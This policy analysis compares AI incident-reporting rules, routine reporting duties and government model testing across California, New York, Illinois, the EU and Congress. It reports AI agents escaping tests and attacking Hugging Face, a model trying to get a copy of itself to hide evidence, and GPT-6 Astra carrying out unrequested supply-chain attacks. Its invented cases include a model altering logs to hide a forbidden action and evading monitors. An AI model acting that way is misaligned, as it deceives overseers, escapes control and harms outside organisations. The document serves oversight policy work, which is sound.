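The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can depend on such wording. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Assuming the episode was a critical safety incident, the report was due around 10 June if OpenAI discovered it in late May, when an internal team saw agents going online. That was a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it connected its two investigations, the report was due on 4 August. The two deadlines are 55 days apart, whereas replacing California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours would bring the report forward by 12 days.

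Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, which favours the earlier date. But in May the team saw agents breaking rules in a test, and it is hard to call that discovering the incident when most of the incident had not happened yet. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI filed a report. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

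A deadline that starts at "reasonable belief" is harder to postpone than one that starts with a formal finding, because it depends on what the company knows and not on when someone signs a memo. But it still does not start until the company learns the facts. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from 19 June and did not read them until August, and none of these deadlines would have started to run in between.

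### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition, almost word for word. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, with the same thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) as in SB 53's whistleblower rules;
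- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A capability gain is not on the list of reportable incidents. A company whose model suddenly became able to design a nerve agent would have no incident to report until the model used that ability. This is odd, because the lawmakers wrote in their findings, in AGORA's text, that incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". New York's findings contain nearly the same words, but the definitions that follow these findings mostly require an injury before there is an incident to report.

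If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was injured, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Read literally, even the 24-hour rule would not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and a theft of weights doesn't become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, however dangerous the thief's plans. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage or loss, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company must report. The EU Code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days.

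Deception is the only incident on the states' list that is reportable without any harm, but two conditions narrow it considerably. The exclusion for tests has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately try to get their models to lie and might do so less often if they had to tell the government each time a model did. The condition about catastrophic risk is more troublesome, because the developer judges whether it is met. For instance, when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, it was plausibly using a deceptive technique against OpenAI, but the company could plausibly have decided that the episode showed no material increase in the risk of 50 deaths.

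New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025, which covered events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Unauthorised access to the weights could count, as could a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The rule never took effect because Hochul negotiated a replacement with the legislature and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

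### Three invented cases

Suppose that in 2027 a company with more than $500 million in revenue has a model that is above the legal computing threshold, runs in all three states and is on sale in the EU.

In the first case, staff confirm on day 0 that a new version of the model has tripled the speed of the company's AI research. The model follows its instructions and harms nobody, so the company never has to file an incident report. If the company thinks the gain adds to catastrophic risk, it might include the gain in one of the periodic summaries of risk from internal use that the states also require.

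In the second case, the company catches the model deceiving its overseers during testing. If the test was designed to provoke deception, no state requires a report. Suppose instead that it was an ordinary programming test. Staff notice altered logs on day 0, and by day 4 they have established that the model changed the logs to hide a forbidden action, in a way that points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's safety committee formally agrees on day 10. The company must report to Illinois and New York by day 7, though it would have until day 13 in New York if it persuaded a court that the deadline runs from the committee's decision. It must report to California by day 19 or day 25, depending on what "discovering" means. The EU Code requires no report, because the deception hasn't led to a death, a security breach or any other serious harm.

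In the third case, the model escapes from a test on day 0, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files. Its developer learns on day 9 that its model was responsible. Nobody is injured and the loss is far below $1 billion, so the escape alone triggers no report in any of the three states. The EU Code gives the developer until day 14 to report the breach if it is serious.

| Case | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
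|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap in research ability | None due | None due | None due | None due |
| Deception in a test designed to provoke it | None due | None due | None due | None due |
| Deception in an ordinary test, with materially higher catastrophic risk | Day 19 or 25 | Day 7, or arguably 13 | Day 7 | None due |
| Escape without injury | None due | None due | None due | Day 14 |
| Escape that causes a death | Day 24 | Day 12 | Day 12 | Day 14 |

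The last row assumes that the developer learns of both the death and its model's role on day 9. If more deaths were imminent, the developer would have until day 10 to tell the police or another suitable authority in the three states.

An escape that injures no one could still be reportable in the states under the rule on deception. A model that hid its network traffic from the company's monitors would arguably meet that rule, and a successful attack on a real company is decent evidence of increased risk. The deadlines would then be the same as in the last row. This is probably the best argument that the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53, although it depends on details of the agents' behaviour and on how a court would read "materially increased". The break-in doesn't appear to qualify on other grounds. Baker Botts noted in November that the incidents leading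 AI companies had recently disclosed had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

### Proposals in Congress

Two bills in the House of Representatives would fill different parts of this gap.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), gives a developer seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The penalty is up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. What is unusual is the list of reportable things, which includes capabilities as well as accidents:

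- abilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure;
- abilities that could give people without the means to build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons serious help in doing so;
- evidence that a model can materially accelerate or automate AI research, where the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
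- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, escape oversight or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of weights, and attempts at theft that had a credible chance of success;
- near misses, in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm.

Under this bill, the leap in research ability in the first invented case could be reportable by day 7. However, the evidence must show that the model sped up research "when unprompted", so a developer could argue that the bill doesn't cover a model that did so because staff asked it to. The deception in the ordinary test would be reportable by day 11 and the escape by day 16, with no need to show a risk of 50 deaths.

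If the bill's cyber provision had been in force when Anthropic staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic had known then how well the model could exploit software flaws, the company would have had to report this by 3 March. That is 26 days before the earliest date on which good evidence shows that US officials knew about the model. The Commerce Department would first have to decide which models the law covers, and the bill gives it 180 days after enactment to do so.

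The bill also lets officials use a report only to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, not to regulate the developer in other ways or bring other enforcement actions against it. Companies would have less reason to write evasively, but reports would be somewhat less useful to regulators.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, keeps the states' list of incidents but removes most of the conditions about harm. Unauthorised access to weights and "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define, would count whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, and law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury were imminent. State attorneys general could opt in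 to receive the reports. Developers, including smaller frontier developers, could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The escape without injury would be reportable by day 12 and the deception by day 7, but the leap in research ability would still not be an incident.

Anthropic's draft bill would also give a reporting duty to outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each large developer and its models. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to inform the department. An evaluator who spotted the danger on day 10 of a 60-day review could therefore lawfully wait until day 63. Baker Botts writes that developers would have to report major safety incidents,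 but the published accounts give no deadline for those reports.

The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, so the faster research in the first case would probably not qualify. In a post on X quoted by CNA, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these proposals is law. Moran's bill had one sponsor and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day he introduced it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the FRONTIER Act as part of the most serious bipartisan effort so far. As of mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law. On 5 November, Baker Botts called Anthropic's text an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Bills that do not pass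 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Three days or fifteen

Lawmakers have been moving towards shorter deadlines. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, says that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft allowed 15 days and that the cut to 72 hours was probably right given the week's events. The final text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

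The case for fast reporting is strongest while an incident is still going on. An agent that has broken into one company may be breaking into others, which can change their passwords only if somebody warns them. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Moran argued more broadly, when he introduced his bill, that the government needs the information "to act quickly". The bill would also require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

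A company that reports after three days will often know very little. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and an early report about the agents in May would have described a few of them on the internet without permission. The state laws require the first report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. A thin report on day 3 is still better than a full one on day 15 if more detail follows. But in all three states the developer "may" amend its first report and does not have to. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Moran's bill would also require further reports as new information arrived. Adding a duty to update to the state laws would answer much of the objection about thin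 reports without extending the deadlines.

Broad definitions are more likely than short deadlines to produce too many reports. Under the present state definitions, an official might wait years for a report. Moran's categories could produce far more, since models that run billions of tasks will sometimes try to get around a restriction. If one run in ten million did so in a way that fitted his description, a billion runs would generate 100 reports. An office that could assess two a day would take 50 days to reach the last of them, about four times the 12 days that a 72-hour deadline saves in disclosure over California's. These numbers are invented, and a good office would read the alarming reports first, but its staff would still have to identify them.

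California is now making these choices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. It also argues that the state must ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. Developers could do some of the sorting before they file. They could report thefts of weights, escapes and a short list of dangerous new abilities individually within 72 hours, and report the many minor attempts to dodge a restriction as a monthly count with a few examples. Officials would then see a sudden rise in the count without opening a file for each attempt.

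## Routine reports to regulators on unreleased models

Incident rules leave out most capability gains, but some reporting duties apply even when nothing has gone wrong. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU requires notice of very large models and detailed reports on those that go on the market. These are currently the main rules through which a government could learn about an internal model before it harms anyone.

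| Duty | Where | When it falls due | Does it reach a model the company never releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | California | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | New York | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts | Yes, if the model is at least partly in New York |
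| Published safety framework | California and New York | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Yes, in general terms |
| Transparency report on a model | California and New York | At or before release | No |
| Registration | New York | Before work on a frontier model, then every two years | It names the company, not the model |
| Computing notice | EU | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Unclear |
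| Model report | EU, under the Code of Practice | When the model goes on the market, with later updates | Unclear |

The risk summaries required by California and New York come closest to a regular report on unreleased models. The California Legislature's enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to summarise for the Office of Emergency Services "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that comes from using its models internally. It doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require test results. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), is nearly identical, except that a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different reporting schedule, while in California the developer can choose one and notify the office in writing.

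The word "any" weakens the duty, because developers must summarise only the assessments they have made, and a company that hasn't yet assessed a new model has nothing to summarise. The published frameworks partly solve this. Each large developer must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, how it protects unreleased weights, and which capability thresholds it watches for, and it can owe up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, and according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could promise to assess every new internal model before staff use it, or to assess its internal models once a year, and the law would hold it to whichever promise it made.

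The EU's notice can arrive much earlier. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 operations in training, or once the provider knows that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the American one. A training run that uses 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 90 days passes the EU threshold on the second day, so the notice is due by about day 16, more than ten weeks before the run ends. Officials learn from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

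### Which internal models the rules cover

Kwon and Casper compared these rules in early 2026 and found three gaps in how the rules treat internal use. The rules are unclear about which internal models they cover, they rely on fixed-date checks for systems that can change every day, and they assume that regulators already know about a model before requesting information about it.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope is the phrase "use it extensively internally", which both state laws leave undefined. They point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how many tasks they give it, or how much they rely on its work. They treat the phrase as the threshold that triggers a company's duties, but the legal texts suggest a narrower role. In both laws, the phrase appears only in the list of things a framework must describe, which includes how the company reviews its risk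 assessments before it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The duty to send summaries refers to "internal use" with no minimum, so it covers a model that only ten researchers have tried.

The vague reference to extensive use could still delay a report. A company could let staff use a new model for two months, call this use limited, and postpone the review until it considered the use extensive. Until then, it might have no assessment to summarise. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview before most of its staff got access, but neither state law clearly requires other companies to do the same.

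Neither state requires a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally. The requirement applies once the company makes the model available to a third party, even if only to a few partners, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's law applies only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company whose San Francisco staff were the only users of an internal model could argue that it did not have to send New York a summary.

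It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models, because its duties for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models would qualify under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The recital treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use". Staff generally use a model through software that connects it to other tools, which would count as such a system. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service, but adds that models with systemic risk, the most capable category, should always be covered. No court has tested this reading, and a company could object that a system running only in California has not gone into service in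 the EU.

The Code of Practice requires a detailed model report when a provider places a model on the market, so if internal use counts as placing it there, the report should be due when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper don't draw this conclusion. They expect the EU AI Office to receive mainly a high-level framework for models that stay inside a company, which would be correct only if the recital did not extend to model reports. The difference is large because a model report contains evaluation results and describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, while a framework describes the company's procedures.

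### What can change between reports

Kwon and Casper use the example of a system that a company assesses in January to illustrate the problem with fixed dates. Throughout February, staff train it further on company data, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March it can do substantially more, but the company has reported nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. Small changes can compound quickly, so forty changes that each improve a model by 1 per cent improve it by about 49 per cent.

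SB 53 is weaker here than Kwon and Casper's account suggests. They describe quarterly summaries alongside triggers that companies set for themselves. The law requires a framework to explain when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but those disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany a release. Even if a company admitted that its internal model had changed drastically, it would not have to file a report before its next quarterly summary. The provision on summaries mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but the phrase most naturally refers to updating the reporting schedule.

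Suppose the company assesses the system on 15 January and files its summary on 31 March. If time horizons double every 89 days, the system's time horizon will have grown about 1.8-fold by the time officials read the summary. On 30 June, just before the next summary arrives, their latest information is 166 days old and the system's time horizon is about 3.6 times the one they read about.

The delay is longest when a gain occurs the day after a filing. A gain on 1 April would go unreported for 90 days, until the 30 June summary, even if the company noticed it immediately. For a gain at a random moment, the average delay would be about 45 days. A company that took longer to recognise and assess a gain could leave it out of the next summary. The dates below are invented and assume that the office needs 30 days to understand a summary.

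| | Assessment takes 30 days | Assessment takes 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 April | 1 April |
| Staff notice it | 21 April | 21 April |
| Assessment ends | 21 May | 5 July |
| Next summary | 30 June | 30 September |
| Officials understand it | 30 July | 30 October |
| Total delay | 120 days | 212 days |
| Growth in time horizon at an 89-day doubling time | 2.5-fold | 5.2-fold |

A Californian developer could lengthen both delays by filing every six months. At the 9-day doubling time considered earlier for a fast takeoff, ten doublings could occur even in the 90 days between filings.

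Quarterly summaries help most with models that stay inside a company for longer than a quarter. If SB 53 covered Anthropic and the company filed at the end of each quarter, California would have received a summary on 31 March 2026, 35 days after staff gained wide access to Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had been privately warning federal officials for at least two days, and it announced the model a week later. Anthropic might have left the model's hacking ability out of the summary, because attacks that people direct fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

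The EU Code ties new assessments to events instead of dates. Signatories must evaluate a model again when its training compute, run-time compute or access to tools passes certain thresholds, and must update its model report when its capabilities change materially. A sudden gain could therefore prompt a report within days. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and it must reassess only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has undermined its earlier safety case. The company in the January example could make its forty changes under the Code without updating its report if it judged each one immaterial.

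Kwon and Casper consider triggers that would leave less to the company's judgement. A regulator could require a report once the company had used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. That trigger would be hard to dispute but might have little to do with danger. The regulator could instead require a report when the company began to rely on a model for important work or gave it access to sensitive infrastructure. Those criteria track risk better, but officials would depend on the company to tell them when it had met one. Using both would probably be best, with the computing power threshold as a backstop in case a company did not consider its own changes important.

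### Models that regulators have not heard of

Officials need to know which companies have internal models before they can ask about them. New York's registration rule provides part of this information. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement with its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is under 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest large developer.

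New York will know from the list which companies to contact, but not which models to ask about. A company could register in January 2027, start using a far more capable model in February and not have to file a new statement until 2029 unless something in the first one changed. The office could change this without new legislation, because the law lets it decide what the statement must contain and add reporting requirements by regulation. Asking each developer to list the frontier models its staff used, and to add new ones within a few days, would close much of the third gap.

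California has no register of covered developers. It relies on companies to recognise that the law covers them, so if one sent no summaries, the state might not know that any were missing.

The EU's computing notice is better suited to this problem, since it concerns a particular model and can arrive during training. But only "providers" must give notice, and the Act defines them partly by whether they put models or systems on the market or into service. A company that planned to keep a model in-house could therefore claim that it did not have to give notice. The notice also does not cover capability gains from better software around a model.

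Another weakness is that neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires officials to review the summaries they receive. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only incident reports. It lets officials send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government but doesn't mention summaries, and it limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, might never see a summary. New York's law does allow the state office that receives summaries to share them with other government bodies.

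### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions about internal models, for use in both public documents and confidential reports under the state laws and the EU Code.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What this would add to a state summary |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of computing power that goes to running internal models | Evidence of a gain even if the company sees no catastrophic risk |
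| Usage | The tasks staff give the models; how long models work without human steering; how much of the training pipeline an expert reviews | Signs that AI is taking over research |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to fool them; scores on tests for deception and other misbehaviour | Some basis for judging the company's claim that it has limited the risk |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | A way to tell whether a discovery would reach anyone who could act on it |

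The capabilities row would make the most difference. A company whose new model tripled the speed of its research could leave that out of a state summary, but this proposal would require it to describe the change. The test scores may be less useful than they once were, because the best models score near the maximum on some of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

They accept that companies may not answer everything, and pick four priorities: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond; how internal models differ from public ones in capability; what safeguards are in place; and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the second directly concerns capability gains. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments were running and how long each had lasted. That seems the wrong choice for a government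 trying to measure how far behind it is. A company could supply a start date for each model in minutes, and without one an official could read a detailed account of a model's abilities and still not know whether staff had been using it for a week or a year.

Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, whichever came first. In the worst case above, a gain on 1 April that staff noticed on 21 April could reach officials that month instead of at the end of June. They don't specify how many days a company would have to report a significant change, or exactly what counts as one. They favour an idea from Delaney and colleagues, who would require a new report whenever a change invalidated the company's published safety case, its argument that a system is acceptably safe. Larger changes would require fuller reports,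 so a company with little to report could mostly reaffirm its previous one. Frequent changes might tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly.

Most of the cost would come at the start, when a company had to compile an inventory of its internal models. The inventory would be useful to regulators because current state filings don't have to include one.

Longer reports are not necessarily more accurate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside could check, but think the incentive to mislead is weak because published frameworks leave a written record. Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These deterrents depend on contrary evidence coming to light. Customers might find such evidence when using a public model,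 but for an internal model it would probably take an accident, a leak or an outside test.

### What regulators have received so far

There is no public count of the summaries California has received. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article from February 2026 or earlier, reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was listing contact details on its website in the meantime. A large developer that followed the default schedule from January should have filed about three summaries by the end of September. The office's first annual report, due from January 2027, is only required to cover critical safety incidents, so the number of summaries may stay unknown.

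It is also unclear what the EU AI Office has requested or received. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which can show which models officials know about but not when they found out.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies check them. The statute provides for little of this checking, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary.

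In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways for outsiders to verify the companies' safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, released on 18 November, would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing could therefore begin before a model's first summary. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is similar to a figure on Charnock and colleagues' list. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

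## Government testing and technical expertise

A government that receives a developer's report, or the model itself, still needs time to work out what the information means. This time is the assessment delay, *a* in the earlier formula. Officials need access to a working model, preferably one without safeguards, because a refusal conceals what the model could have done. They then have to test it, which takes METR one to two weeks or more. Someone must judge what the scores mean for hospitals or power stations, and that judgement has to reach someone with the power to act. In Australia, news of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

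Testing probably takes longer as models do more on their own. Evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that they also have to read every step the agent took, since it can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way. La Nación published the AP story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

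The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test AI models on national security questions, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, a chemist without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. By mid-October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies let CAISI test models before public release, and they often supply versions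 with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is an average of between one and two a month since 2024. It is hard to tell from this rate whether CAISI could keep up with five companies that each release several models a year.

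Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies with testing agreements as every major American frontier lab, but they do not include Meta or Safe Superintelligence. The agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not passed the draft bills that would give CAISI permanent legal standing. Presumably, a commerce secretary could legally close CAISI and a company could legally refuse a test.

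CAISI has also lost two directors in quick succession. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, after four days. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but White House officials were worried about his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation on 21 July, the same day OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

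### Staff and pay

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that it has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. CAISI gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget according to the AP. If that ratio is right, UK AISI spends about $80 million a year, and the £360 million probably covers about six years.

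UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". CAISI's budget would cover about 50 salaries of $195,000, or five of $2 million, with nothing left for computers. People's willingness to accept lower pay has been enough to staff a 100-person institute in London, but it might not be enough for one that had to test every developer's models continuously.

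Governments also struggle with conflicts of interest, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Burns had also given up his shares but still lost his job. A government that won't hire former employees of AI companies will have fewer people who can recognise a surprising result, and its assessments will probably take longer.

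### What the British testers can and cannot see

UK AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. In 2026, the institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

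These are tests of safeguards, and they matter most for a product the public will use. They are less useful for measuring a capability gain. A company's own researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which refuse nothing and so have no safeguards to get past. For those models, officials mainly need to know how capable the model is and how that has changed since the last one. UK AISI does test capabilities. By late May it had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

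The institute has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their best models. Its testers can measure a finished model's capabilities but would not see the training curve that a company might have used to predict them.

Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office can legally compel developers to cooperate. Under articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand information and documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI gives companies free advice on their models' weaknesses, while the AI Office may use what it finds as evidence for a fine. If a company refuses to share a model voluntarily,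 the office has to send a request and wait for an answer before it can compel access.

### The 30-day preview

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate route to early access. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" get it. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

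The White House finalised the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Semafor reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and do not plan to release the details. It also cites a Politico report that the framework would cover only the top models from American developers.

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the real purpose of the 30-day preview is to give the government a head start on hacking tools and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair description of what 30 days can achieve. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows by about 26 per cent during the preview. In the fast-takeoff case, with a doubling time of 9 days, it would grow tenfold, and the model would already be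 far behind the company's best by the time officials finished testing it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could spot an error. It proposes handing part of the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. It acknowledges that an extra assessor would take more time. That could be a serious drawback under a 30-day limit, though a slower, correct assessment within the limit is better than a faster, wrong one.

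A more basic weakness of the framework is that officials have to decide whether a model is above the threshold before they request the model, but they would need either the model or the developer's own test results to decide. The first contact therefore still depends on the company, as in the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe.

### Two evaluations in time

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are the two models for which the dates are clearest, although several are still missing.

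| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had wide access | 24 February 2026 | Unknown |
| Government testers received it | Unknown; CAISI was reportedly testing it by 21 April | Unknown |
| US officials knew of its abilities | By 29 March | By 7 August, from a public statement if not sooner |
| First release | 7 April, to partners | 3 September, to selected customers |
| UK AISI published findings | 13 April | 28 September |
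| Release to published findings | 6 days | 25 days |

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its results within six days of the model's announcement, though it may have had access before then. Security experts cited the findings widely. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still lacked access to the model eight days later, so it could read UK AISI's assessment but could not check it.

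The institute found more alarming behaviour when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other organisations then install. Astra carried out such an attack in simulation in 29.2 per cent of runs, on targets outside its assignment, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Customers had been using Astra, with its safeguards on, for more than three weeks by the time the public learned of this.

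OpenAI issued its own public warning about Astra on 7 August. If the government received Astra a full 30 days before the first customers did, American testers had it by 4 August, three days before the warning. Nobody has confirmed this.

It is also unknown when ministers heard about either model. In Britain such news could reach them quickly, since in May the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister. But the government rarely reveals which models its testers have. In January a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without a list of tested models, outsiders cannot tell which ones no government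 has tested.

### Models that never come up for testing

Most of this access depends on a release date. The 30-day preview ends when the first partners get access, and CAISI and UK AISI describe their work as pre-deployment testing. A model that a company keeps for its own staff has no release date, so nothing in these arrangements requires the company to give governments access to it.

CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models are the best evidence against this worry. However, some of those models may have been waiting for release, and Mythos Preview, which went only to partners, may be one of them. Even if CAISI has tested purely internal models, it did so because a company offered them.

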